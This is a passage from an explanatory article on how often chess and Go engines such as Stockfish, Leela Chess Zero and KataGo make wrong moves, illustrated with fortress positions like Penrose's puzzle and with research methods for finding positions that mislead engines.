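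We can learn little from these numbers about Stockfish as people normally use it, with an enormous search. Sadmine and colleagues let both engines search 400 positions per move in four selected sets. Errors fell sharply and Leela stayed ahead, but Stockfish at its fastest searches that many positions in about a microsecond. They also set both engines to a rating of 2850, apparently with an option that makes Stockfish play below full strength. With a queen on each side and no search, Leela erred in 0.15 per cent of positions in the earlier study and 0.96 per cent in the later one, so an error rate applies only to a particular network with particular settings.

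When White had a queen and rook against a single pawn, Stockfish was about five times as likely to make an error if White was attacking the pawn, which looks odd to a chess player. White was attacking the pawn in 87 per cent of the positions Stockfish got wrong, compared with 57.5 per cent of those it played correctly. Sadmine and colleagues find this worrying but don't explain it. Stalemate may be part of the reason, since capturing the pawn can leave Black's king without a legal move.

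Leela is surely more accurate than the amateurs, but the studies don't show by what factor. Dividing the amateurs' 4.5 per cent by Leela's 0.0004 per cent would not give a fair measure, because they were tested under different conditions. The amateurs faced positions that had come up in their games, often with seconds left, while Leela faced every suitable arrangement of the pieces, including many that no game would reach.

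### How often KataGo's moves are wrong

Go has no tablebases like those of chess, but a program can solve some positions near the end of a game. By then, safe stones may divide the board into small areas that don't affect one another. An exact solver can analyse each area separately, work out how much a move there is worth, and combine the results. This is much faster than searching the whole board, and it can solve endings more than 60 moves long.

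In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to test KataGo on 22 problems by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first in each and can win by half a point. KataGo's strong network found a winning move in 58 per cent of them without search and 74 per cent with 100 visits. Berlekamp and Wolfe designed these atypical endings to be hard, with many moves of nearly equal value, but not to fool an engine.

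KataGo did much better on easier positions. Husna and Müller took 126 positions from games in which the solver played both sides, starting from slightly altered versions of nine of the problems. The strong network found a correct move in 94 per cent of these without search and 98 per cent with 100 visits. On another 371 positions from simplified versions of one problem, it scored above 99 per cent with or without search.

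Winning a game takes a series of correct moves, and with a margin of half a point, one slightly worse move is enough to lose. When KataGo played against the solver from the positions in the first of these collections, using 500 visits per move, it kept the win in 90.8 per cent of the games.

Husna and Müller report that KataGo has trouble with long corridors of similar value, and often prefers a simple capture that is worth slightly less. In one of the original problems, only one move wins. KataGo never settled on it, even with more than 200,000 visits, and switched between three losing moves. It put White's chance of winning below 40 per cent, although White has a forced win. In an altered version of another problem, KataGo found a winning move after 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one. It rated White's chances highly after both the winning and the losing moves.

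### When a wrong move implies a wrong verdict

All these error rates are for moves. Suppose White has a forced win but plays a move that only draws. If White had correctly judged the positions after that move and after a winning move, White would have played the winning move. So White must have overrated the drawn position, underrated the won one, or both.

This reasoning assumes that White compared the two positions, but a player with three seconds left may not have judged either one. Leela without search doesn't compare them, because it plays the move that its policy output gives the highest probability.

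Even when a blunder reveals a wrong verdict, that verdict may be about the position after the move rather than the one before it. In the altered Go problem, KataGo correctly evaluated White as winning before it chose a losing move, but wrongly evaluated White as still winning afterwards. In the problem with a single winning move, it misjudged the starting position as well.

A correct move is weak evidence that the player judged the position correctly, because the player only has to rank that move above the others. Haque and colleagues give an example with a queen on each side, where one queen move wins and another draws. Leela's value output is +0.35 after the winning move and +0.01 after the drawing one, so it ranks the winning move higher even though that move's true value is +1.

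In another of their examples, each side has a king and one pawn, and White wins by advancing the pawn two squares. Both pawns then promote, and White wins Black's new queen with a series of checks. Leela's policy output slightly favours the pawn move, so Leela plays it without search. But its value output is only +0.11, close to a draw, after this move and +0.15 after a king move that leads to a draw. With a search of up to 1,600 visits, Leela therefore chooses the king move. It switches to the pawn move at about 2,700 visits, after the search has reached positions in which Black loses the new queen.

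Leela can also evaluate a position as winning when it isn't. In a position with a pawn one step from promotion against a rook, one king move throws away the win, yet Leela's value output after it is +0.91. Two other king moves keep the win, but Leela needs about 12,000 visits to rank one of them higher.

None of these studies counts wrong verdicts across a whole table. Haque and colleagues leave the accuracy of the value output for future work. The studies also leave out lost positions, which a player may believe are drawn, as the experts did with two bishops against a knight. A defender in that ending could play perfectly and still be wrong about the result.

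### From small endings to full boards

Small endings are the easiest positions for checking an engine, but search also works unusually well in them. With four pieces on the board, a search of a few hundred visits often reaches a promotion or capture that settles the game. In a middlegame, the search usually has to stop long before such a point, so it has less chance to correct the network's errors.

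The error rates don't grow steadily enough with the number of pieces to allow an extrapolation. Leela's rate without search rises eightfold from four pieces to five in Haque's results, but the five-piece figure comes from a single ending, which Haque chose partly for its difficulty. Sadmine and colleagues tested a broader set of endings, and their counts give a rise from 0.9 to 1.7 per cent for Leela and from 1.5 to 1.6 per cent for Stockfish. The networks might even judge middlegames better than some of these endings, because their training included more middlegames.

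In Go, the exact solver works only once the board has split into separate areas surrounded by safe stones. The test therefore covers counting small gains, but not the large fights over whether a group lives or dies.

Self-play games give indirect evidence that engines also make mistakes in full games. Haque, Husna and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that White and Black each win some of the games an engine plays against itself. Perfect play from the same starting position would always give the same result, so some of those games must contain errors. The results don't show how common the errors are or which moves were wrong.

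Researchers have measured how often programs choose wrong moves in at least one complete game. John Romein and Henri Bal solved awari, a game in which players sow seeds around a board and capture them, and then checked the moves of two leading programs from a tournament in 2000. One program had played a correct move 82 per cent of the time and the other 87 per cent, although Husna and Müller note that people had assumed both were almost perfect.

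## On which composed chess positions do people and engines disagree?

In March 2017 the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose published a chess position intended to show that people can understand things that computers cannot. A club player can recognise it as a draw in about a minute, while the engines of the time scored it as an overwhelming win for Black. Yet the same engines chose the drawing moves when they played White. In other composed positions an engine does lose the game because of its wrong verdict, and in some the engine correctly judges a position that the expert misjudges.

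### The Penrose position

White is to move. Players name squares by file, a to h from White's left, and by rank, 1 to 8 from White's side.

| | King | Queen | Rooks | Bishops | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | e2 | – | – | – | a2, b3, c4, c6 |
| Black | a6 | a5 | a4, b5 | e5, f4, g3 | a3, a7, b4, b6, c5 |

If a queen is worth nine pawns, a rook five and a bishop three, Black is 29 pawns ahead, but only its bishops can move. Black's own pieces occupy every adjacent square the queen and rooks could move to. The only empty square next to Black's king is b7, which the white pawn on c6 attacks. All five black pawns are blocked and have nothing to capture.

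All three bishops move on dark squares and White's pawns stand on light squares, so the bishops can never take the pawns. White can move the king between e2 and f3 forever, because both squares are light and no black piece can attack either one. Let S be the set of positions with White's king on e2 or f3, the bishops anywhere on the dark squares, and everything else where it started. Black has no move that leaves S, and White always has one that stays in it, so the argument works at any depth.

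White has seven legal moves, and the four king moves all draw. The other three, which take one of the rooks or advance the pawn from c6, let Black's pieces out.

The engines of 2017 gave Black an enormous advantage. *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness?* (ChessBase, 2017) reported 31.72 pawns from an old version of Fritz and 24.91 from Houdini. *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* (Doggers) reported that Stockfish 8 still showed 28 after five minutes. More time did not help the engine whose log Dann Corbit posted in zenpawn's forum thread *Penrose Puzzle*. It reached depth 63 after examining 592 million positions, but its score was −27.98 at every depth from 17 onwards.

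The score stays the same because every line that keeps the position closed ends with the same pieces on the board. Only a draw by rule can change it, and the fifty-move draw is a hundred half-moves away. Black can also avoid repetition, because the three bishops can be arranged on the 26 free dark squares in 2,600 ways. When ChessBase removed two bishops, Fritz found the draw in seconds, probably because a single bishop soon runs out of new squares.

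### What the position says about human understanding

The Penrose Institute, which launched at the same time to study consciousness, blamed the number of possibilities, claiming in its announcement that the bishops force a search exceeding "all the computational power on planet earth". Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020) reports that James Tagg, the Institute's director, told the Telegraph that the puzzle needs far too many calculations for today's supercomputers.

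This confuses sequences of moves with positions. The number of sequences grows very quickly, but they keep passing through the same positions. With the blocked pieces fixed, White's king has at most 51 squares and the bishops have 2,600 arrangements, which makes about 265,000 positions, counting either side to move. H. G. Muller, a chess programmer, estimated in zenpawn's thread that a computer could build a complete table for three bishops against a king in about a tenth of a second. A program would first have to establish that nothing else can move, which takes a simple check of which piece blocks which. Engines lacked this check because their developers build them to beat other engines, and positions like this hardly ever come up.

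Penrose has suggested that the brain may work like a quantum computer and so solve problems that ordinary computers can't. The position doesn't support this idea, since an ordinary program can carry out the argument people use. It does show that a person can notice a useful argument without being told to look for it, which the engines of 2017 could not do.

The Institute's scientists also claimed, wrongly, that computers consistently fail to find the right move. In Corbit's log, the engine chose a safe king move at every depth after the first. Corbit also tried Komodo 10, which settled on the king move even as its score sank to −33. Its search had found that taking the rook on b5 allows mate in seven. A score of −33 is badly wrong for a draw, but it still ranks above being mated, and that ranking is enough for White to hold the position. Shortly after the challenge, a column in Business Standard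 also noted that an engine defends the position flawlessly while scoring it as lost.

*On human and computer intelligence in chess* (Friedel, 2017) describes a similar case from 1979. The program CHESS 4.8 had a pawn one step from promotion against the queen of David Levy, an international master. The program scored its position as completely lost, but it defended perfectly and drew.

A wrong score can matter even if the moves are right. Some engine tournaments stop a game early and award a win if the scores are high enough, and a contributor to *Penrose Puzzle* noted that this would turn the draw into a loss. Researchers at DeepMind later used variations of the position to test a team of varied players.

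### When the defender has to choose the fortress

In the Penrose position, the defensive wall is already in place. An engine's evaluation matters much more if the defender still has to build the wall, especially if doing so requires sacrificing material.

W. Rudolph published a study of this kind in 1912. White has two bishops and eight pawns against two rooks, a bishop and eight pawns, and has to draw. White first gives away a bishop with check on a4. (If Black's king declines it, White wins.) White then advances four pawns in turn, each with check. The black king retreats from a4 through b5 and c6 to d7, and captures White's other bishop on d8. White then completes the wall by moving a pawn to f5.

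White now has only the king and eight pawns, and is behind by the equivalent of 13 pawns on the usual count. But on each of the eight files, a white pawn stands directly in front of a black one. The white pawns are all on light squares, so Black's dark-squared bishop cannot attack them, and Black's own pawns, all on dark squares, stop it from getting past. The rooks have no open file and cannot attack a white pawn along a rank. Black can only offer a rook where a white pawn could take it, since a capture would open the wall of pawns. White declines and keeps moving the king.

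This study is a much better test than Penrose's because an engine that scores positions by material has to give up two more bishops, making its own score worse, to save the game. Friedel set it as a challenge for computers in 1992, and ChessBase reported in 2017 that engines playing White still chose the wrong plan and lost.

Friedel then published a challenge from Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster who had worked on IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. White is again to move and draw:

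| | King | Rook | Other pieces | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | d2 | d7 | – | a2, b4, c3, d4, e3, f2, g2 |
| Black | h5 | b8 | bishop f7, knight b7 | a4, b5, c4, d5, e4, g4 |

White's rook attacks both the knight and the bishop. White should take the knight, even though Black's rook can recapture, and then close the kingside by moving a pawn to g3 and bring the king to g2. Black's bishop cannot get past Black's own pawns, and White's king keeps the rook from entering along the h-file. Taking the bishop looks natural because it is undefended, but Black then moves a pawn to g3 and gets the better game.

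Black does better to decline the offer and move the rook to f8, so that it can reach the h-file before White's king is ready. White closes the kingside anyway and, a few moves later, sacrifices a rook on h6. Black's king takes it but then blocks Black's own rook, which gives White's king just enough time to reach g2.

Even then White can't move at random. When the black rook is on the h-file, White's king must guard the entry squares from g1 or g2. When the rook goes to a4, Black threatens to give it up for the pawn on b4 and free a black pawn on the c-file, so the king must be on f1, close enough to catch that pawn. The fortress holds only because the king can switch between these two tasks in time.

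In an earlier version from 2006, with slightly different piece placement, Illescas wrongly believed that taking the knight was enough to draw. The defensive idea was real, but Illescas overlooked the one reply that defeats it. Black declines by playing the rook to f8, and the rook eventually gets to h1.

### How Nakamura beat Rybka

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, exploited the same weakness in a real game in 2008, when he beat Rybka, then the top engine, with three minutes for each side. Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* describes how Nakamura let the engine gain space until the pawns locked together, then gave up both rooks for less valuable pieces. Rybka's extra material counted heavily in its score, but rooks need open lines and there weren't any.

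If Rybka had kept shuffling its pieces, the game would have been a draw. As the fifty-move limit approached, its search could finally reach that draw, which it scored as zero. A pawn move would restart the count and keep the score positive, so Rybka played one. This was a serious mistake because it opened the position for Nakamura's pieces. Rybka was also very short of time and missed a chance to build a fortress of its own. Nakamura won after 271 moves, having promoted most of the pawns to bishops for fun.

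In the Penrose position, overrating Black does no harm to an engine that plays White. Rybka made the same kind of error about its own side. It could have drawn, but it overrated its position, avoided the draw and lost.

### Trapped pieces, zugzwang and breakthroughs

A count of material also misleads when a piece is permanently trapped. In a 1986 game against Hans Ree, Vlastimil Hort gave up a rook and then placed a bishop so that Ree's queen had no moves. Ree had a queen against a bishop, but Hort's pawns were all safe and his bishop could shuttle along its diagonal indefinitely, so the players agreed to a draw. In *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand* (2021), Copeland gives an example in which the player with the trapped piece loses. Vladimir Kramnik shut in Nigel Short's bishop on b3, and an engine at first underestimated how bad this was for Short.

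Sometimes a queen has plenty of room and is trapped anyway. A contributor to Lejeune's thread *Hard-Talkchess-2020 set, final release*, about a collection of hard test positions, proposed this one, with White to move:

| | King | Major piece | Knights | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | g2 | rook h6 | c2, d3 | a4, b2, c3, e5, h4 |
| Black | d8 | queen d7 | – | a6, b6, c7, h7 |

White moves a knight to d4, which allows Black's queen to give check on g7 and then take White's rook. White moves the king to h3 and the other knight to f4. Black's queen now has eleven legal moves. After eight of them White can capture it at once, and after the other three a knight check on e6 attacks both king and queen. Black can still move the king, so the game isn't over. The contributor reported that only one engine, Sting 27, found the first knight move. To choose that move, an engine has to give up a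 rook for a queen that it won't win for several moves, if ever.

Engines have trouble with zugzwang when it is many moves away, because one of their shortcuts assumes that having to move is never a disadvantage. Copeland's example is a game between two engines, Stoofvlees and Stockfish. On move 21 Stoofvlees advanced a pawn one square to h3, and much later Stockfish ran out of useful moves. Stockfish detected the problem too late and lost. The loss doesn't prove that the position after the pawn move was a forced win, since Stockfish may have made a mistake afterwards.

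The opposite mistake is to treat a defence as solid when a sacrifice breaks it. The standard example is an ending attributed to Martín Ortueta and José Sanz, from Madrid in the 1930s. Sanz, as Black, takes a pawn on b2 with the rook, and White's knight recaptures. Black then pushes a pawn from c4 to c3, attacking the knight. If the knight goes to d3 to stop the pawn, Black advances a second pawn from c5 to c4, which uncovers a check from the bishop on b6, and then takes the knight with that pawn. If White's rook captures the bishop instead, Black plays the same pawn to c4, taking d3 away from the knight. Black then has only pawns against a rook and knight, but White cannot stop a pawn from promoting.

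Business Standard wrote in 2017 that even modern engines took quite a few seconds to find the idea. So engine and expert did disagree, but only briefly, because the line is short and forcing and a search finds it. According to the column, chess historians say the game may never have taken place.

### When the expert is wrong

In the second game of their 1997 match in New York, Deep Blue attacked world champion Garry Kasparov's queen by moving its rook to a6 on move 45. Exchanging queens would have left Kasparov, who was playing Black, in a hopeless position, and he resigned. Within hours, analysts found that the position was apparently a draw.

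Hartston (1997), in *Chess*, gives the defence. Black moves the queen to e3, deep in White's position, and lets White capture a bishop on d6. Black then plays a quiet rook move to e8. In the main line, Black's queen keeps checking White's king, and White can never escape the checks. One computer suggested advancing White's h-pawn one square to avoid this. In further analysis, Black replies by advancing its own h-pawn to support a queen check on g4 at the end of a long variation.

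People easily miss quiet moves like these when the position already looks lost. Deep Blue also missed the queen move. When its programmers later entered the move, it searched for several minutes and scored the position as a draw.

In 2017, members of a computer-chess forum, including Tsvetkov, re-examined the position in the thread *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*. Two attempts to win it for White, with takebacks allowed and no clock, ended in draws. One participant concluded that the rook move only draws and that White had two stronger queen moves. If that is right, Deep Blue turned a win into a draw with the move that made Kasparov resign.

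Tsvetkov disagreed, arguing that White wins in 90 per cent of all lines. Even if that were true, White would not have a forced win, because Black needs only one defence that holds. But Tsvetkov also asked whether anyone could prove the draw in every variation, and nobody could. He posted a Stockfish 8 score of about +10 for a pawn ending, while another member's copy gave 0.00 for nearly the same position. That member blamed the difference on a wrongly entered position.

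In 2021 Copeland reported that current engines show the draw immediately. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* more cautiously calls the position "possibly drawn". The evidence for a draw is strong, because concrete lines lead to perpetual check and engines agree. There is still no complete proof, and the position has too many pieces for a tablebase.

People also trust fortresses that don't hold. In a 1959 game against Ferriz, Norman Whitaker gave up a rook for a knight to reach an ending with a rook against a queen. He announced that it was a draw, arguing that the queen could not give mate alone and that Black's king and pawn could not get close enough to help. The argument was sensible in general, but White's rook was unprotected in that exact position. Tablebases show that Black wins in 19 moves, beginning with a queen check on c7, the only winning move. Whitaker might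 have been right if the rook had been protected.

A strong defence in practice can be just as deceptive. In 1997, Valery Salov defended with a rook against Viktor Korchnoi's queen by keeping the rook on the fifth rank, where it stopped Black's king from advancing. Korchnoi tried to win for more than thirty moves and then agreed to a draw, although tablebases show that he had a forced win. The winning plan was too difficult to find at the board, so this was not a case of the players overlooking a simple tactic.

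Experts can be tempted by material too. In 1970 László Hazai, facing a difficult ending, left his queen where Arshak Petrosian's knight could take it. Petrosian took it, and Hazai recaptured with a pawn, sealed the remaining gaps and drew against Petrosian's queen. McShane (2025) notes in *Man and machine* that analysis shows Petrosian could have won by delaying the capture. Copeland wrote in 2021 that engines would also take the queen.

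### How lists of hard positions age

Pierre Nolot, writing for a French chess magazine, collected eleven positions from real games that the computers of the day could not solve. They appeared on an internet newsgroup in 1994. In the first, from a 1990 world championship game between Kasparov and Karpov, White sacrifices a knight on h6. Nolot ran the Novag Diablo, a chess computer, on the position for 14 months and a day, until a power cut stopped it. By then it had examined more than 80 billion positions. It had found the sacrifice after seven and a half months, but for the wrong reason, since it rated White's position as worse and chose the move as a try for a draw.

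A development version of Stockfish 14, running on hardware from 2020, ranked the sacrifice first after searching 7.7 million positions in one second. If the Diablo searched at a steady speed, it needed several thousand times as many positions to find the move. So faster hardware explains only part of the improvement. The rest comes from better evaluation and better decisions about which moves to skip.

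Some of Nolot's answers also look doubtful now. In the ninth position, engines prefer a different sacrifice from his, and Nolot seems to have withdrawn the problem. In the eleventh, published analysis claimed a win for White, but Black has a queen move that leads to perpetual check. Because a test suite scores engines on agreement with its answer key, an engine could lose marks on these positions for a correct answer.

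Vincent Lejeune's more recent collection shows how much an engine's settings matter. In results from 2020 that Lejeune and other forum members posted, Stockfish 9 solved 130 positions and Stockfish 11, released two years later, solved 141. An engine called Bluefish solved 159 with its normal settings and, in Lejeune's list, 181 with a setting for tactics. Another program's tactical setting raised its score from 125 to 155. An engine that considers more unlikely moves solves more puzzles, but it also spends time on moves that rarely matter in a game. Developers may therefore accept that their engines fail some puzzles in exchange for stronger play.

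Lejeune cut the set to 114 positions in 2021, and the best two engines listed solved 84 and 80 of them. In the same thread, Uski relayed a score of 80 for Leela Chess Zero with 30 seconds per position on an ordinary graphics card, and found it better than Stockfish 14 on a home computer. These tests used different machines and time limits, so the scores don't give a reliable ranking. The scores are also about five years older than the current engines.

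The clearest recent disagreement comes from a game that Stockfish and Leela played in April 2025. Stockfish, as White, had an attack on Black's king and a rook for a bishop and a pawn, and it scored a win as practically certain. On move 47 Leela gave up its queen on f5 and set up a fortress that White's queen and rooks could not enter. McShane, a grandmaster, writes that people can easily see what Stockfish could not. Stockfish manoeuvred for more than thirty moves, then gave up its rooks in a failed attempt to break through. The game ended in a draw after 132 moves, though Stockfish won the match.

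That game was a failure of one engine, not of engines in general, since Leela had found the idea. It also predates Stockfish 18 by about nine months, going by the release dates in Computer Chess Index (2026). The Stockfish team reports that version 18 is better at detecting stalemates as well as handling fortresses, but its announcement gives no scores for particular positions. For version 19, the team removed a second, smaller network that had weakened the engine in some positions. Earlier versions used that network mainly when one side was far ahead in material, as in most composed fortresses, so removing it may help with them.

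In December 2025, members of the same forum were disputing whether a borderline position, which Stockfish scored at +2.64, was really a draw (de Groot, 2025, *+2.64 of stockfish is probably a draw*). One member suggested that White had missed a win a move earlier, and supported this with analysis by a November 2025 version of Stockfish, the engine whose score was in dispute.

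## How can a computer find positions that mislead engines or people?

Many of the people who composed misleading chess positions knew what engines get wrong. A computer doesn't need that knowledge, because it can try hundreds of thousands of positions, but it does need a way to tell when an engine has made a mistake. Tablebases give the correct result only for endings with few pieces, so researchers have instead compared an engine's evaluation of a position with that of a stronger version of the engine, with its evaluation of an equivalent position, or with its evaluation after a longer search.

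### Go stones that change nothing

An image-recognition program can mistake one object for another after a change to the picture that no person would notice. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for a similar weakness in Go. Anyone can see an extra stone on a Go board, so they added stones that make no difference to the game and checked whether the engine still played well.

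One example from Lan and colleagues comes from a game that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind Go program, played against itself. Black can kill a group of white stones by playing at E1 (column E, row 1), and KataGo finds this move with 50 visits. After Lan and colleagues added stones at B19, on the top edge, and P1, on the bottom edge, KataGo preferred E11, which saves four black stones but gives up much more territory.

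To find such positions automatically, they needed a better judge than the engine under test. They used KataGo with a large network and 800 visits, and called it the *examiner*. Let V(s) be the examiner's estimate of the probability that the player to move wins from position s, and v(s) the estimate of the engine under test. The program adds one stone, or one of each colour, to get a position s′ with the same player to move. It treats the two positions as equivalent if

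$$|V(s)-V(s')|\le 0.1$$

If the program adds two stones, each must pass a similar test on its own. Otherwise a useful black stone could cancel out a useful white one, and a person would struggle to confirm that nothing had changed. The program adds stones only inside territory that one player already controls, where an extra stone rarely matters.

The added stones might mislead the examiner too, so Lan and colleagues have it also evaluate the position after the move it preferred on the original board, and they keep whichever result is better for the player to move. KataGo can then serve as the examiner even when KataGo is the engine being tested.

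The program records a *wrong estimate* if v was within 0.15 of V on the original board but differs from V by at least 0.5 on the altered board. It records a *losing move* if the engine chose a sound move on the original board but chooses one on the altered board that, according to the examiner, lowers its winning probability by at least 0.5. The original move must still be good on the altered board, and the new move must be bad on the original board, so that a person can compare the two directly.

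An average game yields about 600,000 altered positions, and giving each one 800 visits would take too long. The program saves time by working backwards from the end. If a stone on some point would gain territory late in the game, it would probably have gained territory earlier, when the area was more open. So once the program finds that a point matters, it skips that point in all earlier positions.

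A bigger saving comes from a simple inequality. If s′ is equivalent to s and the engine's estimate for it is wrong by at least 0.5, then

$$|v(s')-V(s)|\;\ge\;|v(s')-V(s')|-|V(s)-V(s')|\;\ge\;0.5-0.1=0.4$$

The program already has V(s), and computing v(s′) without search takes only one network evaluation. If the two values are less than 0.4 apart, the position cannot qualify, and the program drops it without sending it to the examiner. This check removes more than 99 per cent of the candidates. The whole method is usually more than 100 times faster than sending every candidate to the examiner.

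### How often the added stones worked

Without search, KataGo was easy to mislead. Lan and colleagues tested it on 99 games from five sources, and with up to two added stones they found a wrong estimate in practically every game and a losing move in 92 per cent. They then let KataGo search, using 19 of AlphaGo Zero's games against itself. The table gives the share of games in which they found an error:

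| KataGo's visits | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong estimate, one stone | 100% | 89% | 84% | 53% |
| Wrong estimate, up to two stones | 100% | 95% | 89% | 58% |
| Losing move, one stone | 84% | 95% | 79% | 21% |
| Losing move, up to two stones | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% |

According to the paper's abstract, KataGo plays a losing move at 50 visits in 58 per cent of games, but the detailed results give 68 per cent (13 of the 19 games). In those results, 58 per cent (11 games) is the figure for wrong estimates.

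A game counts as a success if even one altered position in it misleads KataGo. In the search for losing moves at 50 visits, the program tested KataGo on about 90,000 positions per game, so KataGo played acceptably in nearly all of them.

Three amateurs, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, checked 100 randomly chosen examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of them, and reached the same view of the rest after longer thought and discussion. Lan and colleagues also showed them the engine's moves before and after the change. The amateurs could confirm every losing move that an engine played without search, but only 70 per cent of those it played with search, because search tends to avoid the most obvious mistakes. Since they were shown the correct move, we don't know how often they would have found it themselves.

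A weaker judge can also be a program. Lan and colleagues repeated the experiment in NoGo, a relative of Go in which captures are illegal, with a traditional search program as the judge. This program had lost all 1,000 of its games against the engine under test, but in half of the 20 games they tried, they found a mistake by the engine's network that the program could identify.

Stronger engines were not always harder to mislead. KataGo wins more than 99 per cent of its games against Leela Zero, an open-source Go engine, when both use 800 visits. But when neither engine used search, the program looking for misleading positions needed only about 6,000 attempts per game to make KataGo's estimate wrong, compared with 38,000 for Leela Zero. KataGo's choice of moves, however, was the hardest to upset of the four engines tested.

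### Are these fair positions?

One objection is that the engine may be reacting to a strange move history rather than misreading the board. Its network receives recent moves as well as the current position, and the most recent moves are now pointless stones in settled territory. Lan and colleagues found some support for this. In the example above, KataGo's network finds E1 even without search if the history shows White's last real move as the latest one. Averaging the network's policy over two different orders of the same moves also reduced the share of games with a losing move, from 84 to 58 per cent with one stone and from 100 to 89 per cent with up to two. The history therefore explains some of the errors, but most remain.

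Such positions are also unlikely to arise in real games. Because the same player is to move before and after the change, the engine must have wasted a turn by passing or placing a pointless stone. Lan and colleagues had no way to make an engine do that. Other researchers have trained programs to steer a whole game into a position the engine misjudges.

Fifty visits is also very little search. Lan and colleagues reply that at 50 visits some engines already play better than people. But with one added stone, the share of games with a losing move fell from 79 per cent at 25 visits to 21 per cent at 50. KataGo was also used to identify the mistakes, with 16 times as many visits and a hint. The experiment shows that a few irrelevant stones can mislead a network and a short search, but it gives no error rate for KataGo at the thousands of visits where Wang and colleagues found it far stronger than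 any person.

### Verdicts that cannot both be right

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found errors without a stronger judge by checking whether a model's answers contradicted each other. If a forecaster gives a team a 50 per cent chance of winning a tournament and a 40 per cent chance of surviving its first round, we can tell that at least one number is wrong without knowing anything about the team.

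Chess has similar relations between positions, and Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero on four of them:

- **Swapped colours.** If White gets Black's position and Black gets White's, with the other side to move, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
- **Turned boards.** Without pawns or castling, a chessboard has no direction, so rotating or reflecting the position changes nothing.
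- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, the position has the same true value before and after it.
- **Recommended moves.** The evaluation should stay about the same after the engine's own preferred move.

Let e(p) and e(q) be the engine's evaluations of two positions that have the same true value V, all from the same player's point of view. Then

$$|e(p)-e(q)|\le|e(p)-V|+|e(q)-V|$$

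At least one evaluation is therefore off by at least half the gap between them. This is true whatever V is, but the gap doesn't show which evaluation is worse. Small gaps are normal, since an evaluation is only an estimate and usually becomes more definite as the game goes on.

In the recommended-move check, a sharp change in Leela's evaluation after its recommended move is played shows an inconsistency, even if the move is bad and changes the position's true value. Leela's evaluation of a position is its evaluation of the move it recommends, so both numbers are evaluations of the same continuation.

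Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games for all the checks except turned boards. For that one they generated 200,000 random positions with eight pieces, one more than the complete tablebases cover. Leela used 400 visits per position and scored each on its usual scale from −1 to +1. The table shows how often the gap exceeded a given size:

| Gap larger than | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
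|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turned boards | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

Serious contradictions are rare, at 0.09 per cent, but that is still about 180 of the 200,000 positions. The rate for turned boards depends partly on the test's use of the largest gap among several versions of each board. The positions are also unlike those in master games, where boards without pawns seldom occur.

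In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move to e8. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because White now had a mating attack, so its first estimate was wrong. Before the move, Leela had to divide its 400 visits among Black's options and White's replies to each. Afterwards, it could use all 400 on the position with the rook on e8. If the policy had given White's best reply a low prior, the first search may never have tried it.

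### More search and a directed hunt

Longer searches made Leela more consistent. The share of recommended moves with a gap above 0.25 was 11.2 per cent without search, 0.2 per cent with 400 visits and 0.03 per cent with 3,200. Increasing the visits eightfold, from 400 to 3,200, reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of gap counted. If the trend continued, reducing the failures to a tenth would take roughly 13 to 80 times as much search.

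Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures, so Fluri and colleagues also used a *genetic algorithm*, which improves a population of candidates by selection and random change. It began with 1,000 random boards and scored each by the gap between Leela's evaluations of the board and the same board rotated 180 degrees. Boards with large gaps were more likely to survive. The program exchanged pieces between the survivors and made small changes, such as moving one piece or replacing both players' knights with bishops. It started again after at most 20 generations and stopped once it had examined 50,000 positions.

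With 1,600 visits per position, 0.05 per cent of random boards had a gap above 0.5. In three runs of the genetic algorithm, the share was between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent. One run found a gap above 1, which the random search had not. A gap that large means Leela was off by more than 0.5 on at least one of the two boards.

Stockfish 15.1 also gave inconsistent evaluations. Its search was limited to 81,000 positions, a tiny fraction of the usual number, to make it about as strong as Leela at 400 visits. At that setting, 1.1 per cent of its recommended moves and 0.9 per cent of its colour-swapped positions had a gap above 0.5. These rates are not comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish reports a certain win as soon as its confidence is high enough, while Leela does so only when it has found a forced mate.

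Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation was more consistent than its neural network when Fluri and colleagues let it search 4.1 million positions, the number it needed to play equally well. When it searched only 81,000, it was about as inconsistent as the network or worse. The longer search, rather than the choice of evaluation, seems to have improved its consistency.

An engine can pass all these checks and still be wrong, because an error that affects related positions equally produces no contradiction between them. In the Penrose position, for example, an engine's wrong score would probably have stayed much the same after the recommended king move.

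### Puzzles that a short search gets wrong

In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), Feng, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the difference between a short search and a long one to look for positions that surprise people. The short search stands in for a player's first impression, and the long one for the truth.

The team began with about 4.4 million puzzles that Lichess had extracted from its users' games. A chess position can be written as a line of text that lists the contents of each square, and they trained a network to predict the next character in these lines. The network could then generate new positions one character at a time. Nearly all of these were legal, but only 0.22 per cent were the kind of puzzle the team wanted.

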